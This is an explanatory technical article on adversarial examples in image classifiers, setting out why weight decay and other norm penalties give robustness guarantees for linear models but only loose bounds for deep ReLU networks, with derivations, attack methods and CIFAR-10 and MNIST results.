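# Why weight decay and other parameter-norm penalties do not make deep networks adversarially robust

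## What are weight decay and adversarial robustness, and why would one be expected to give the other?

Weight decay is a common training technique that shrinks each of a neural network's weights slightly towards zero at every update. A network is adversarially robust if it still classifies an input correctly after someone has changed that input by a small amount chosen to cause an error. One would expect weight decay to help because small weights should limit how much a change in the input alters the output, making it hard for a small change to cause an error. This argument is nearly exact for linear classifiers. But deep networks misclassify imperceptibly altered images even though practitioners almost always train them with weight decay.

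An image classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel intensities, and computes a score for each class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the weights $\theta$, often millions of numbers arranged in matrices, layer by layer. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ is large when the correct class $y$ scores poorly against the others. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Standard training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over unperturbed examples, and this average does not include the loss at nearby points.

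### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that the model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimization to look for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and they found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried.

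Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed direction is zero on average, so noise mostly misses the directions that affect the network's output. Good average behaviour is therefore little evidence of adversarial robustness, which depends on the worst case.

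A change counts as small if its size, measured by a norm, stays within a limit called the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that fixes the norm and the budget, with budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. The track with the most entries uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which means each colour value can move by at most 8 of its 256 levels.

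A robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on the same leaderboard.

### Adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The direct way to raise it is to put the attack into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

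$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and finds the worst perturbation $\delta$ for one example. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed example. Adversarial training does both at every step, and with $\varepsilon=0$ it reduces to standard training.

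Danskin's theorem justifies the alternation when the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neural networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. The alternation requires more computation because every weight update needs several extra passes through the network to find the perturbations.

### How attacks measure robust accuracy

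Robust accuracy is ideally the share of inputs on which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so in practice researchers run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every error the attack finds is real but a better attack might find more. A weak attack can therefore overstate the model's robustness but not understate it.

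The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the input gradient, the derivative of the loss (or of a score) with respect to the input rather than the weights, whose size gives the rate at which the output can change near that input. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each step moves every coordinate by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big),$$

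where $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. More steps make a stronger attack. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

PGD can still fail badly, and the usual remedy is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. The third minimizes the size of the perturbation instead of maximizing the loss within a fixed size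 limit, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. On 49 models from published defence papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. One model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the first attack alone and 0.00% under the full ensemble. AutoAttack remains the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

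One failure of PGD that Croce and Hein diagnosed is directly related to the size of weights. Multiplying all the logits of a classifier by a large constant leaves every prediction the same, but the probability of the correct class approaches 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the model appears robust. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the input gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement of robustness.

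AutoAttack avoids this trap in one of its PGD versions with a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits, the basic form of that loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Weight decay tends to shrink logits. If an experiment compares several strengths of weight decay using only a cross-entropy attack, a difference in logit size can look like a difference in robustness.

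### Weight decay and other parameter-norm penalties

In its commonest form, weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_j\theta_j^2 .$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term contributes $2\lambda\theta_j$ to the gradient, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies each weight by $1-2\eta\lambda$ before subtracting $\eta$ times the gradient of the original loss. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, that factor is 0.9999. The shrinkage in one step is tiny, but training takes many thousands of steps. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, so with them adding the penalty is no longer equivalent to shrinking the weights directly. Practitioners use weight decay mainly to improve accuracy on unseen data, and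 adopted it long before anyone worried about adversarial examples.

Weight decay belongs to a family of parameter-norm penalties, which are terms that grow with the size of the weights. An L1 penalty sums the weights' absolute values instead of their squares and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. A spectral penalty targets the spectral norm of each layer's matrix $W$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector and equals its largest singular value. Weight decay uses the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L2 penalty is the sum of $\|W\|_F^2$ over the layers. The spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its Frobenius norm.

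All these penalties depend only on the weights, so the data affect them only through the weights that training produces. In the min-max objective, by contrast, the perturbation depends on the example, its label and the current shape of the network's function near that example.

### Why small weights ought to help

Robustness depends on the input-space margin, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's decision changes. If the margin, measured in the same norm as the perturbation, exceeds $\varepsilon$, no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ or less can change the decision.

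A bound on how fast the scores change gives a bound on the margin. Write $m(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{i\neq y}z_i(x)$ for the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. The Lipschitz constant $K$ of this lead is the largest ratio of the change in $m$ to the change in the input; the constant is global if it covers all inputs and local if it covers only those near $x$. A perturbation $\delta$ can then lower the lead by at most $K\|\delta\|$, which means the prediction stays correct as long as

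$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m(x)}{K}.$$

So the input-space margin is at least $m(x)/K$: a large lead and a small Lipschitz constant together guarantee robustness.

The weights limit $K$ through the spectral norms of the layers. In a network that alternates matrix multiplications with the rectifier $\max(0,\cdot)$, the rectifier never increases the distance between two vectors, and each matrix multiplies that distance by at most its spectral norm. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network in the $\ell_2$ norm. The same product, times $\sqrt2$, bounds $K$, because $m$ is a difference of two scores. Weight decay reduces the Frobenius norm of each matrix, which is an upper bound on its spectral norm, so in principle a small sum of squared weights should make the function smooth.

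Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalizing the per-layer bounds directly, although their aim was better generalization. They also pointed out that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, even though a small one rules them out. However, a small bound is not enough on its own, because the guarantee depends on the ratio $m(x)/K$, and shrinking the weights can shrink the lead $m(x)$ along with the Lipschitz constant $K$.

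Goodfellow and colleagues listed insufficient regularization among the early speculative explanations for adversarial examples, along with the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They rejected both as unnecessary because a plain linear model with enough input dimensions already has adversarial examples. Many tiny changes to the input add up to one large change in the model's score.

Early evidence also suggested that a simple classifier is not necessarily robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD attacks, the networks collapsed to predicting a single class for every input, even though the same architectures could learn an accurate classifier from unperturbed examples. Larger networks did not have this problem. The suggested explanation is that a decision boundary may have to be more complicated to keep a full $\varepsilon$-ball around each training point on the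 correct side than to separate only the points themselves.

### The gap on CIFAR-10

The leaderboard figures below show clearly that standard training does not make networks adversarially robust. All rows are for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack as listed by RobustBench. The architectures are Wide ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, and the two numbers in each name give depth and width.

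| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, from Mądry and colleagues | adversarial | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial, with 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | adversarial, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first and third rows share an architecture, so network size cannot explain the difference between them, though the extra images complicate the comparison. The last row is the leaderboard's top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher figure, 75.28%, for the most robust model, a variant of the same network called MeanSparse. That figure comes from plain AutoAttack, and an attack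 adapted to the variant lowers it to 73.10%, so even the standard tool can overstate a model's robustness.

Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel puts the average drop at 7.59 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 models on this track, compared with standardly trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The scaling laws in *Adversarial Robustness Limits* also predict that current techniques would level off near 90% robust accuracy even with unlimited computation.

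RobustBench does not state how much weight decay its standardly trained network used, so the 0.0% is not a controlled test of weight decay. However, Wide ResNets are usually trained with it, and the MNIST networks in which Szegedy and colleagues first found adversarial examples were all trained with quadratic weight decay.

So the argument that small weights give a large input-space margin must fail at some step. It requires that a small sum of squared weights produce a small Lipschitz constant around the actual data, and that the lead of the correct class not shrink in proportion to that constant. Which of these conditions hold for linear classifiers, for plain multi-layer networks, and for modern networks whose normalization layers rescale the activations to a fixed size?

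## Why does a norm penalty amount to robustness in a linear model?

A linear classifier computes its score from one weight vector, and a norm of that vector determines exactly how much an attacker can lower the score. Training on worst-case perturbations therefore puts a norm of the weights into the training objective, much as a parameter-norm penalty does. The two objectives have identical solutions for some losses and perturbation budgets but are only similar for others, as when a classifier trained with ordinary weight decay faces an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

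### The worst perturbation of a linear score

Suppose there are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the model predicts the sign of the score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. The product $y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and it serves as the lead of the correct class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=w\cdot\delta .$$

Both $x$ and $b$ cancel, so the attacker's problem is the same at every input. The attacker chooses $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ so that $w\cdot\delta$ shifts the score as far as possible against the label.

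Hölder's inequality limits what any perturbation can achieve:

$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\|\delta\|_p\,\|w\|_q\le\varepsilon\|w\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

The norm $\|w\|_q$ is the dual of the attack's norm, which is the most a linear score can change per unit of perturbation. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the dual is $\ell_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for an $\ell_2$ attack it is $\ell_2$ itself.

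The attacker can always reach this limit. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget every coordinate can move by $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so the best choice is $\delta=-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Coordinate $j$ then lowers the lead by $\varepsilon|w_j|$, and the total is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget the best perturbation points along the weight vector, $\delta=-y\varepsilon\,w/\|w\|_2$, and lowers the lead by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. In general,

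$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)=y f(x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_q .$$

A correctly classified input therefore has an input-space margin of $|f(x)|/\|w\|_q$, the value of $\varepsilon$ at which it reaches the decision boundary. The general lower bound on the margin, the lead divided by the Lipschitz constant, is exact here because a linear score changes at the same rate everywhere.

Suppose a linear classifier for MNIST images, which have 28×28 = 784 pixels, has every weight equal to 0.1. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$ and the $\ell_1$ norm is $0.1\times784=78.4$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, an $\ell_2$ attack lowers the score by 0.28 and an $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers it by 7.84. The $\ell_\infty$ attack does more because it can change every pixel by 0.1, which gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 2.8, or 28 times the $\ell_2$ budget. An image with a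 score of 5 has a margin of about 1.79 in the $\ell_2$ norm but only 0.064 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the $\ell_\infty$ attack succeeds, while the $\ell_2$ attack only lowers the score to 4.72. If the 784 pixel changes had random signs, the score would typically move by only about 0.28.

The table compares this classifier with one that puts all its weight on a single pixel.

| Weights | $\ell_2$ norm | $\ell_1$ norm | Score lost, $\ell_2$ attack at 0.1 | Score lost, $\ell_\infty$ attack at 0.1 |
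|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 weights of 0.1 | 2.8 | 78.4 | 0.28 | 7.84 |
| one weight of 2.8, the rest zero | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Weight decay penalizes both classifiers equally because their weights have the same sum of squares, yet the $\ell_\infty$ attack does 28 times as much damage to one as to the other. With $d$ inputs, the $\ell_1$ norm can lie anywhere between $\|w\|_2$ and $\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$. Weight decay therefore limits the damage from an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but the limit can be too loose by a factor of $\sqrt d$. An L1 penalty is the one that matches an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

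### One budget shared by the whole dataset

Researchers in robust optimization connected penalties with worst-case errors well before anyone found adversarial examples in neural networks. El Ghaoui and Lebret studied least squares in 1997 under the assumption that the input data might be wrong. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the $n$ training inputs and let $y$ now be the vector of their targets. An attacker adds a matrix $\Delta$ whose Frobenius norm is at most $\lambda$, so one budget covers the whole dataset. The worst-case error is then

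$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_F\le\lambda}\|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2=\|y-Xw\|_2+\lambda\|w\|_2 .$$

The proof uses the residuals $r=y-Xw$, the errors on the unperturbed data. The triangle inequality gives $\|r-\Delta w\|_2\le\|r\|_2+\lambda\|w\|_2$, and equality holds when $\Delta=-\lambda\,r w^\top/(\|r\|_2\|w\|_2)$. Row $i$ of this $\Delta$ has length $\lambda|r_i|/\|r\|_2$, so the attacker makes the largest perturbations to the examples that the model already fits worst.

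Because the identity holds for every $w$, minimizing the worst-case error and minimizing the penalized error give the same weights. Ridge regression, which is least squares with weight decay, squares both terms on the right. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) treats the squared and unsquared versions as equivalent problems. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states this precisely for an L1 penalty: for every coefficient in one version, some coefficient in the other gives the same set of minimizers. The two coefficients generally differ, so a ridge coefficient cannot simply be read as a perturbation budget.

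The lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty, protects against a different kind of error. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, considered an attacker who perturbs features instead of examples. Column $j$ of $X$ holds the values of one feature across all examples, and the attacker can change it by an $\ell_2$ length of at most $c_j$. The worst-case error is

$$\|y-Xw\|_2+\sum_j c_j|w_j| ,$$

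because the attacker can point every column's change along the residual vector, with signs that make the effects add up. Equal values of $c_j$ give the lasso in its unsquared form. This also helps explain why the lasso sets many weights to zero: roughly, a feature receives a nonzero weight if it stays relevant under every allowed disturbance. Such a budget suits a sensor whose readings are all slightly off. It does not describe an attack on a single image, even though an $\ell_\infty$ attack on an image also involves the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights.

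Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved the corresponding result for classification. A linear support vector machine, or SVM, minimizes the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-yf(x))$ plus a penalty on the norm of $w$. Let the attacker divide a total budget $c$ among the $n$ training examples in any way, so that $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c$. The worst-case total loss is

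$$\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-y_if(x_i))+c\,\|w\|_* ,$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the attack's norm. The identity requires that no linear classifier separate the two classes perfectly. The hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of lead lost, so a budget $c$ can add at most $c\|w\|_*$. A misclassified example is already on the sloped part of the loss, and an attacker who spends everything on it gets the full amount. If a classifier makes no mistakes, the attacker may have to spend part of the budget just reaching the slope, and the penalty then overstates the damage.

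A penalty of $\lambda\|w\|_*$ on the average loss corresponds to a total perturbation budget of $n\lambda$, or $\lambda$ per example on average. Giving every example its own budget of $c$ would allow perturbations totaling $nc$, which Xu and colleagues considered overly conservative for ordinary noise. But separate budgets are the right assumption for adversarial examples, because an attacker can perturb every test input by the full $\varepsilon$.

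### A separate budget for each example

Adversarial training gives every example the full budget. The result is simple when the loss is a convex function of the linear score, as Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, showed. For a classification loss $\ell$ that falls as the lead grows, the worst-case average is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i f(x_i)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big),$$

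and for squared-error regression with residuals $r_i$ it is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

These formulas remove the inner maximization from the min-max problem, but the weight norm is now inside the loss. It can be separated into a penalty of the same form only if the loss is linear over the range through which the attack moves its argument. With absolute errors, $|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is a loss plus a penalty. With squared errors, there is a cross term, $2\varepsilon|r_i|\,\|w\|_*$, so the strength of the penalty depends on how badly the model fits each example.

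Bertsimas and Copenhaver showed that when a model minimizes an $\ell_p$ norm of the residuals and every example has its own budget, the robust problem equals a norm-penalized problem only for $p=1$ (the sum of absolute errors) and $p=\infty$ (the largest error). Least squares has $p=2$, so the equivalence fails. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget on each example, the robust least-squares problem lies between two L1-penalized problems whose coefficients differ by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is about 245 for 60,000 examples. They also showed that when the equivalence fails, the two problems may have no solution in common for any positive coefficient, so tuning the penalty cannot always recover the robust model.

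The relation is simpler for classification with the hinge or logistic loss. Neither loss rises by more than one unit per unit of lead lost, which gives

$$\ell\big(yf(x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)\le \ell\big(yf(x)\big)+\varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

Adding the penalty to the ordinary loss with coefficient $\varepsilon$ thus gives an upper bound on the adversarial loss. The bound is nearly exact for badly misclassified examples and very loose for examples far on the correct side of the decision boundary.

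### Adversarially trained linear regression

The cross term matters little on some real data. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted linear models to a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each, and traced how the weights changed as the budget or the penalty grew. The weights from $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso, and the weights from $\ell_2$ adversarial training were close to those of ridge regression. But a large enough budget made the adversarially trained weights exactly zero, while ridge regression only shrinks weights towards zero.

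The similarity arises because adversarial training reduces to least squares with an ordinary norm penalty when the targets are positive, the inputs have mean zero and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Under these conditions, all residuals are nonnegative, and their sum is fixed because the predictions average to zero. The cross term is therefore a constant times $\|w\|_*$.

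When there are more weights than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. Adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm for every attack budget below a threshold that can be computed from the data. Ridge regression approaches the fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm only in the limit as its coefficient goes to zero, and the lasso does the same for the $\ell_1$ norm. In synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of the adversarially trained model fell abruptly to zero at the threshold. The smallest-norm solution is therefore robust in this setting, provided that the norm is dual to the one that bounds the attack. For the solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the upper bound on the attack's effect grows with the square root of the number of features.

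The linear problem is also convex, so a solver can find its global minimum. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) used this to build fast solvers in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. Their method for regression solves a series of ridge regressions, another sign that the two problems are closely related.

### Does a penalty inside the loss fade?

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two placements of the penalty for logistic regression, whose loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. Training on the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation changes it to

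$$\log\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-yf(x)}\big).$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ shows how strongly one example pushes the weights to shrink. When $\varepsilon\|w\|_1=2$, the derivative is 0.73 for an example with a lead of 1 and only 0.0003 for an example with a lead of 10. An L1 penalty outside the loss keeps a derivative of 1 however well the model classifies the data. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regarded L1 weight decay as more pessimistic than adversarial training.

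They expected the penalty to overestimate an attack's damage even more with more than two classes. The lead over class $i$ then depends on the difference of two weight vectors, $w_y-w_i$. Penalizing each vector separately counts the damage from a perturbation aligned with each one, but a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all classes.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, disputed that the penalty fades in practice. They argued that it can fade only when the model makes confident, correct predictions, which requires a small $\varepsilon$. When they trained a logistic regression model with $\varepsilon=0.25$, most examples stayed on the nearly linear part of the loss, where a penalty inside the loss function has the same effect as one added to it. The weights kept shrinking, the predictions became less confident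 and the training loss rose.

The two accounts are compatible. The penalty on an example becomes small once $yf(x)$ is well above $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which requires an $\ell_\infty$ margin larger than $\varepsilon$. A linear model can give most examples such a margin when $\varepsilon$ is small, but not when $\varepsilon$ is a quarter of the full pixel range.

Galloway and colleagues also worried that a large $\varepsilon$ could teach the model to prefer wrong predictions. This cannot happen at the minimum of the objective above. Setting all weights to zero gives a loss of $\log 2$, and since the loss is convex, any weights with a lower loss must have an average lead greater than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The concern may still apply before training converges.

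### How smaller weights move the decision boundary

Shrinking $w$ and $b$ in proportion leaves every input-space margin as it was, so weight decay must help by changing the direction of $w$.

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explained how it does this. Let $s(x)$ be the signed Euclidean distance from $x$ to the boundary, so that $f(x)=\|w\|_2\,s(x)$. The training loss depends on the product of the distance and the weight norm. When the norm is large, the hinge and logistic losses penalize essentially only misclassified examples, so training concentrates on the training errors. When the norm is small, every example lies on a nearly straight part of the loss. For logistic regression,

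$$\log\big(1+e^{-y\|w\|_2 s(x)}\big)\approx\log 2-\tfrac12\|w\|_2\,y\,s(x),$$

and minimizing its average maximizes the average distance of the data from the boundary on the correct side. For two classes of equal size, that average distance is half the distance between the class means times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the line joining the means. Strong weight decay turns $w$ towards that line. With weak decay, the boundary can tilt away to fit a few noisy examples, which brings it close to many others.

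Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear SVMs on every pair of MNIST digits, using 3,000 training images per class and 81 strengths of L2 penalty per pair. Training error was lowest with a weak penalty, test error was lowest with an intermediate one, and average distance was greatest with a strong one. But average distance is an imperfect measure of robustness because it does not depend on the offset $b$ when the classes are balanced. At the strongest penalties, some classifiers had the maximum average distance but a badly placed boundary and very high error.

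### Threes against sevens

Goodfellow et al. and Galloway et al. both trained logistic regression to distinguish handwritten threes from sevens. The fast gradient sign method is the best possible $\ell_\infty$ attack on such a model, so the figures below do not depend on the strength of the attack. The first row comes from Goodfellow et al. and the others from Galloway et al.

| Training | Clean error | Error at $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.25 |
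|---|---|---|
| no defence | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 decay, expert initialization | 4% | 59% |
| strong L2 decay, random initialization | about 4% | 64% |
| strong L1 decay, random initialization | about 4% | 43% |
| adversarial training at 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

"Expert initialization" means that training started from the average three minus the average seven, which is close to the direction that Tanay and Griffin favour in their analysis. The second row is weak evidence for weight decay, because this starting point alone reduced the error under attack by 39 percentage points, at a clean error of about 5.2%. The runs from random initialization are more informative, because they show that weight decay alone can make a linear classifier considerably more robust, although clean accuracy falls by a few points.

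The ranking agrees with the dual-norm derivation. At about the same clean error, L1 decay resists the $\ell_\infty$ attack better than L2 decay does, and adversarial training, which puts the $\ell_1$ norm inside the loss, does better still. Galloway and colleagues reduced the adversarial error to 25% with a stronger L1 penalty, but they gave no clean error for that model and doubted that it was robust in general. They also noted that some images perturbed at this budget look ambiguous to people, so zero adversarial error is not a reasonable target.

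Their main argument for weight decay came from an attack in a different norm, one that sets a small number of well-chosen pixels to 1. Changing about 20 pixels reduced the adversarially trained model to chance, while the undefended model resisted the attack and the model with L2 decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. Dual norms suggest why the adversarially trained model was vulnerable. Changing a few pixels by a large amount exploits the largest individual weights, which an $\ell_1$ penalty allows as long as the rest are small. A linear model trained for one attack norm can be weak against another, so this result does not show that L2 decay is better within the budget that adversarial training was meant to cover.

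### What the derivation depends on

The result changes when a model is no longer linear in its input, as with kernel methods. A kernel method maps $x$ to a fixed, possibly infinite set of nonlinear features $\phi(x)$ and fits a linear function $f$ of them. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) showed that if an attacker could perturb the features directly, by at most $\varepsilon$ in the norm of the feature space, the worst-case squared error would again be $(|r|+\varepsilon\|f\|)^2$, where $\|f\|$ is the norm that kernel ridge regression penalizes. A real attacker perturbs the input, and many changes to the features do not correspond to any change in the input, so the formula gives only an upper bound on this error. Finding the exact worst input is generally intractable.

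The exact linear result depends on the following properties, and a deep network has none of them:

- **One weight vector.** The score is a single dot product, so the dual norm of the weights is exactly the Lipschitz constant. In a deep network, the norms of the separate matrices give only an upper bound on that constant.
- **One input gradient.** The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x$ is $w$ at every input, so reducing $\|w\|$ makes the score less sensitive everywhere. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, a linear model cannot be flat near each training point and still give different points different outputs. A deep network can, but the size of its weights does not determine where it is flat and where it is steep.
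- **No redundant parameters.** Each linear score function has exactly one $w$ and one $b$, so the norm of $w$ is a property of the function itself. In a deep network, many settings of the weights with very different norms can compute the same function.

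## How loosely do a deep network's weight norms constrain its distance to the decision boundary?

A deep network has no single weight vector, but near almost every input it behaves exactly like a linear model. This is because of the rectifier, or ReLU, that most image classifiers apply between layers. A unit is active if its input is positive, and it then passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero.

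Let $W_1,\dots,W_H$ be the weight matrices of a network with $H$ layers, and let $D_k(x)$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $k$ that is active at $x$ and a 0 for each unit that is not. As long as no unit switches on or off, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, and their derivatives form the matrix

$$J(x)=W_H\,D_{H-1}(x)\,W_{H-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1 .$$

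The gradient of the lead, $g(x)=\nabla_x m(x)$, is the row of $J(x)$ for the correct class minus the row for the highest-scoring other class. It plays the role that the weight vector $w$ plays in a linear model, but it changes with the input because the set of active units does. If the same linear formula holds all the way to the boundary, the input-space margin is $m(x)/\|g(x)\|_*$.

The formula can be badly wrong if a unit changes state between the input and the boundary. Suppose the input is a single number and the lead is $m(x)=1-10\max(0,x-1)$. At $x=0.9$ the gradient is zero, so the formula puts the boundary infinitely far away, but the boundary is actually at $x=1.1$. A guarantee therefore needs the local Lipschitz constant $K_\varepsilon(x)$, the largest value of $\|g\|_*$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $m(x)>\varepsilon K_\varepsilon(x)$, no perturbation of size at most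 $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction.

Weight decay limits $K_\varepsilon(x)$ only through a chain of upper bounds. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, with $K$ the global Lipschitz constant of the lead,

$$K_\varepsilon(x)\le K\le\sqrt2\prod_{k=1}^{H}\|W_k\|_2\le\sqrt2\prod_{k=1}^{H}\|W_k\|_F\le\sqrt2\Big(\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\|W_k\|_F^2\Big)^{H/2}.$$

The last expression depends only on the sum of squared weights, and it equals the product of the layers' Frobenius norms when those norms are all equal. Each of these inequalities can be loose by many orders of magnitude. Even an exact value of $K_\varepsilon(x)$ would not give the margin without the lead $m(x)$.

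### From the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm

The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, and the spectral norm is its largest singular value. The Frobenius norm of a 512×512 matrix can therefore be anywhere from 1 to $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$ times its spectral norm, depending on how evenly the matrix stretches different directions.

Two linear networks can have the same weight-decay penalty but very different Lipschitz constants. For example, if both have ten 512×512 layers with a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{512}$ each, the sum of squared weights is 5,120 in both. If every layer of the first network is orthogonal, so that it only rotates or reflects vectors, all its singular values are 1 and the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If every layer of the second network has rank one, its only nonzero singular value is $\sqrt{512}$. When each of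 these layers outputs vectors in the direction that the next one stretches, the network's Lipschitz constant is $(\sqrt{512})^{10}=512^5$, or about $3.5\times10^{13}$.

The first network can consist of ten identity matrices, and the second of ten matrices with every entry equal to $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.044$. In the second network, raising all 512 inputs by the same amount raises every output of the first layer by 22.6 times that amount, and each of the next nine layers multiplies the change by 22.6 again. Adding ReLUs would not change this, because every unit stays active when the inputs are positive.

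Strong enough weight decay would rule out the second network. To guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1 from the Frobenius norms alone, each norm would have to fall to 1 and the sum of their squares to 10. But orthogonal layers scaled down that far would each shrink the signal by a factor of 22.6, leaving about 3 parts in $10^{14}$ of it at the output.

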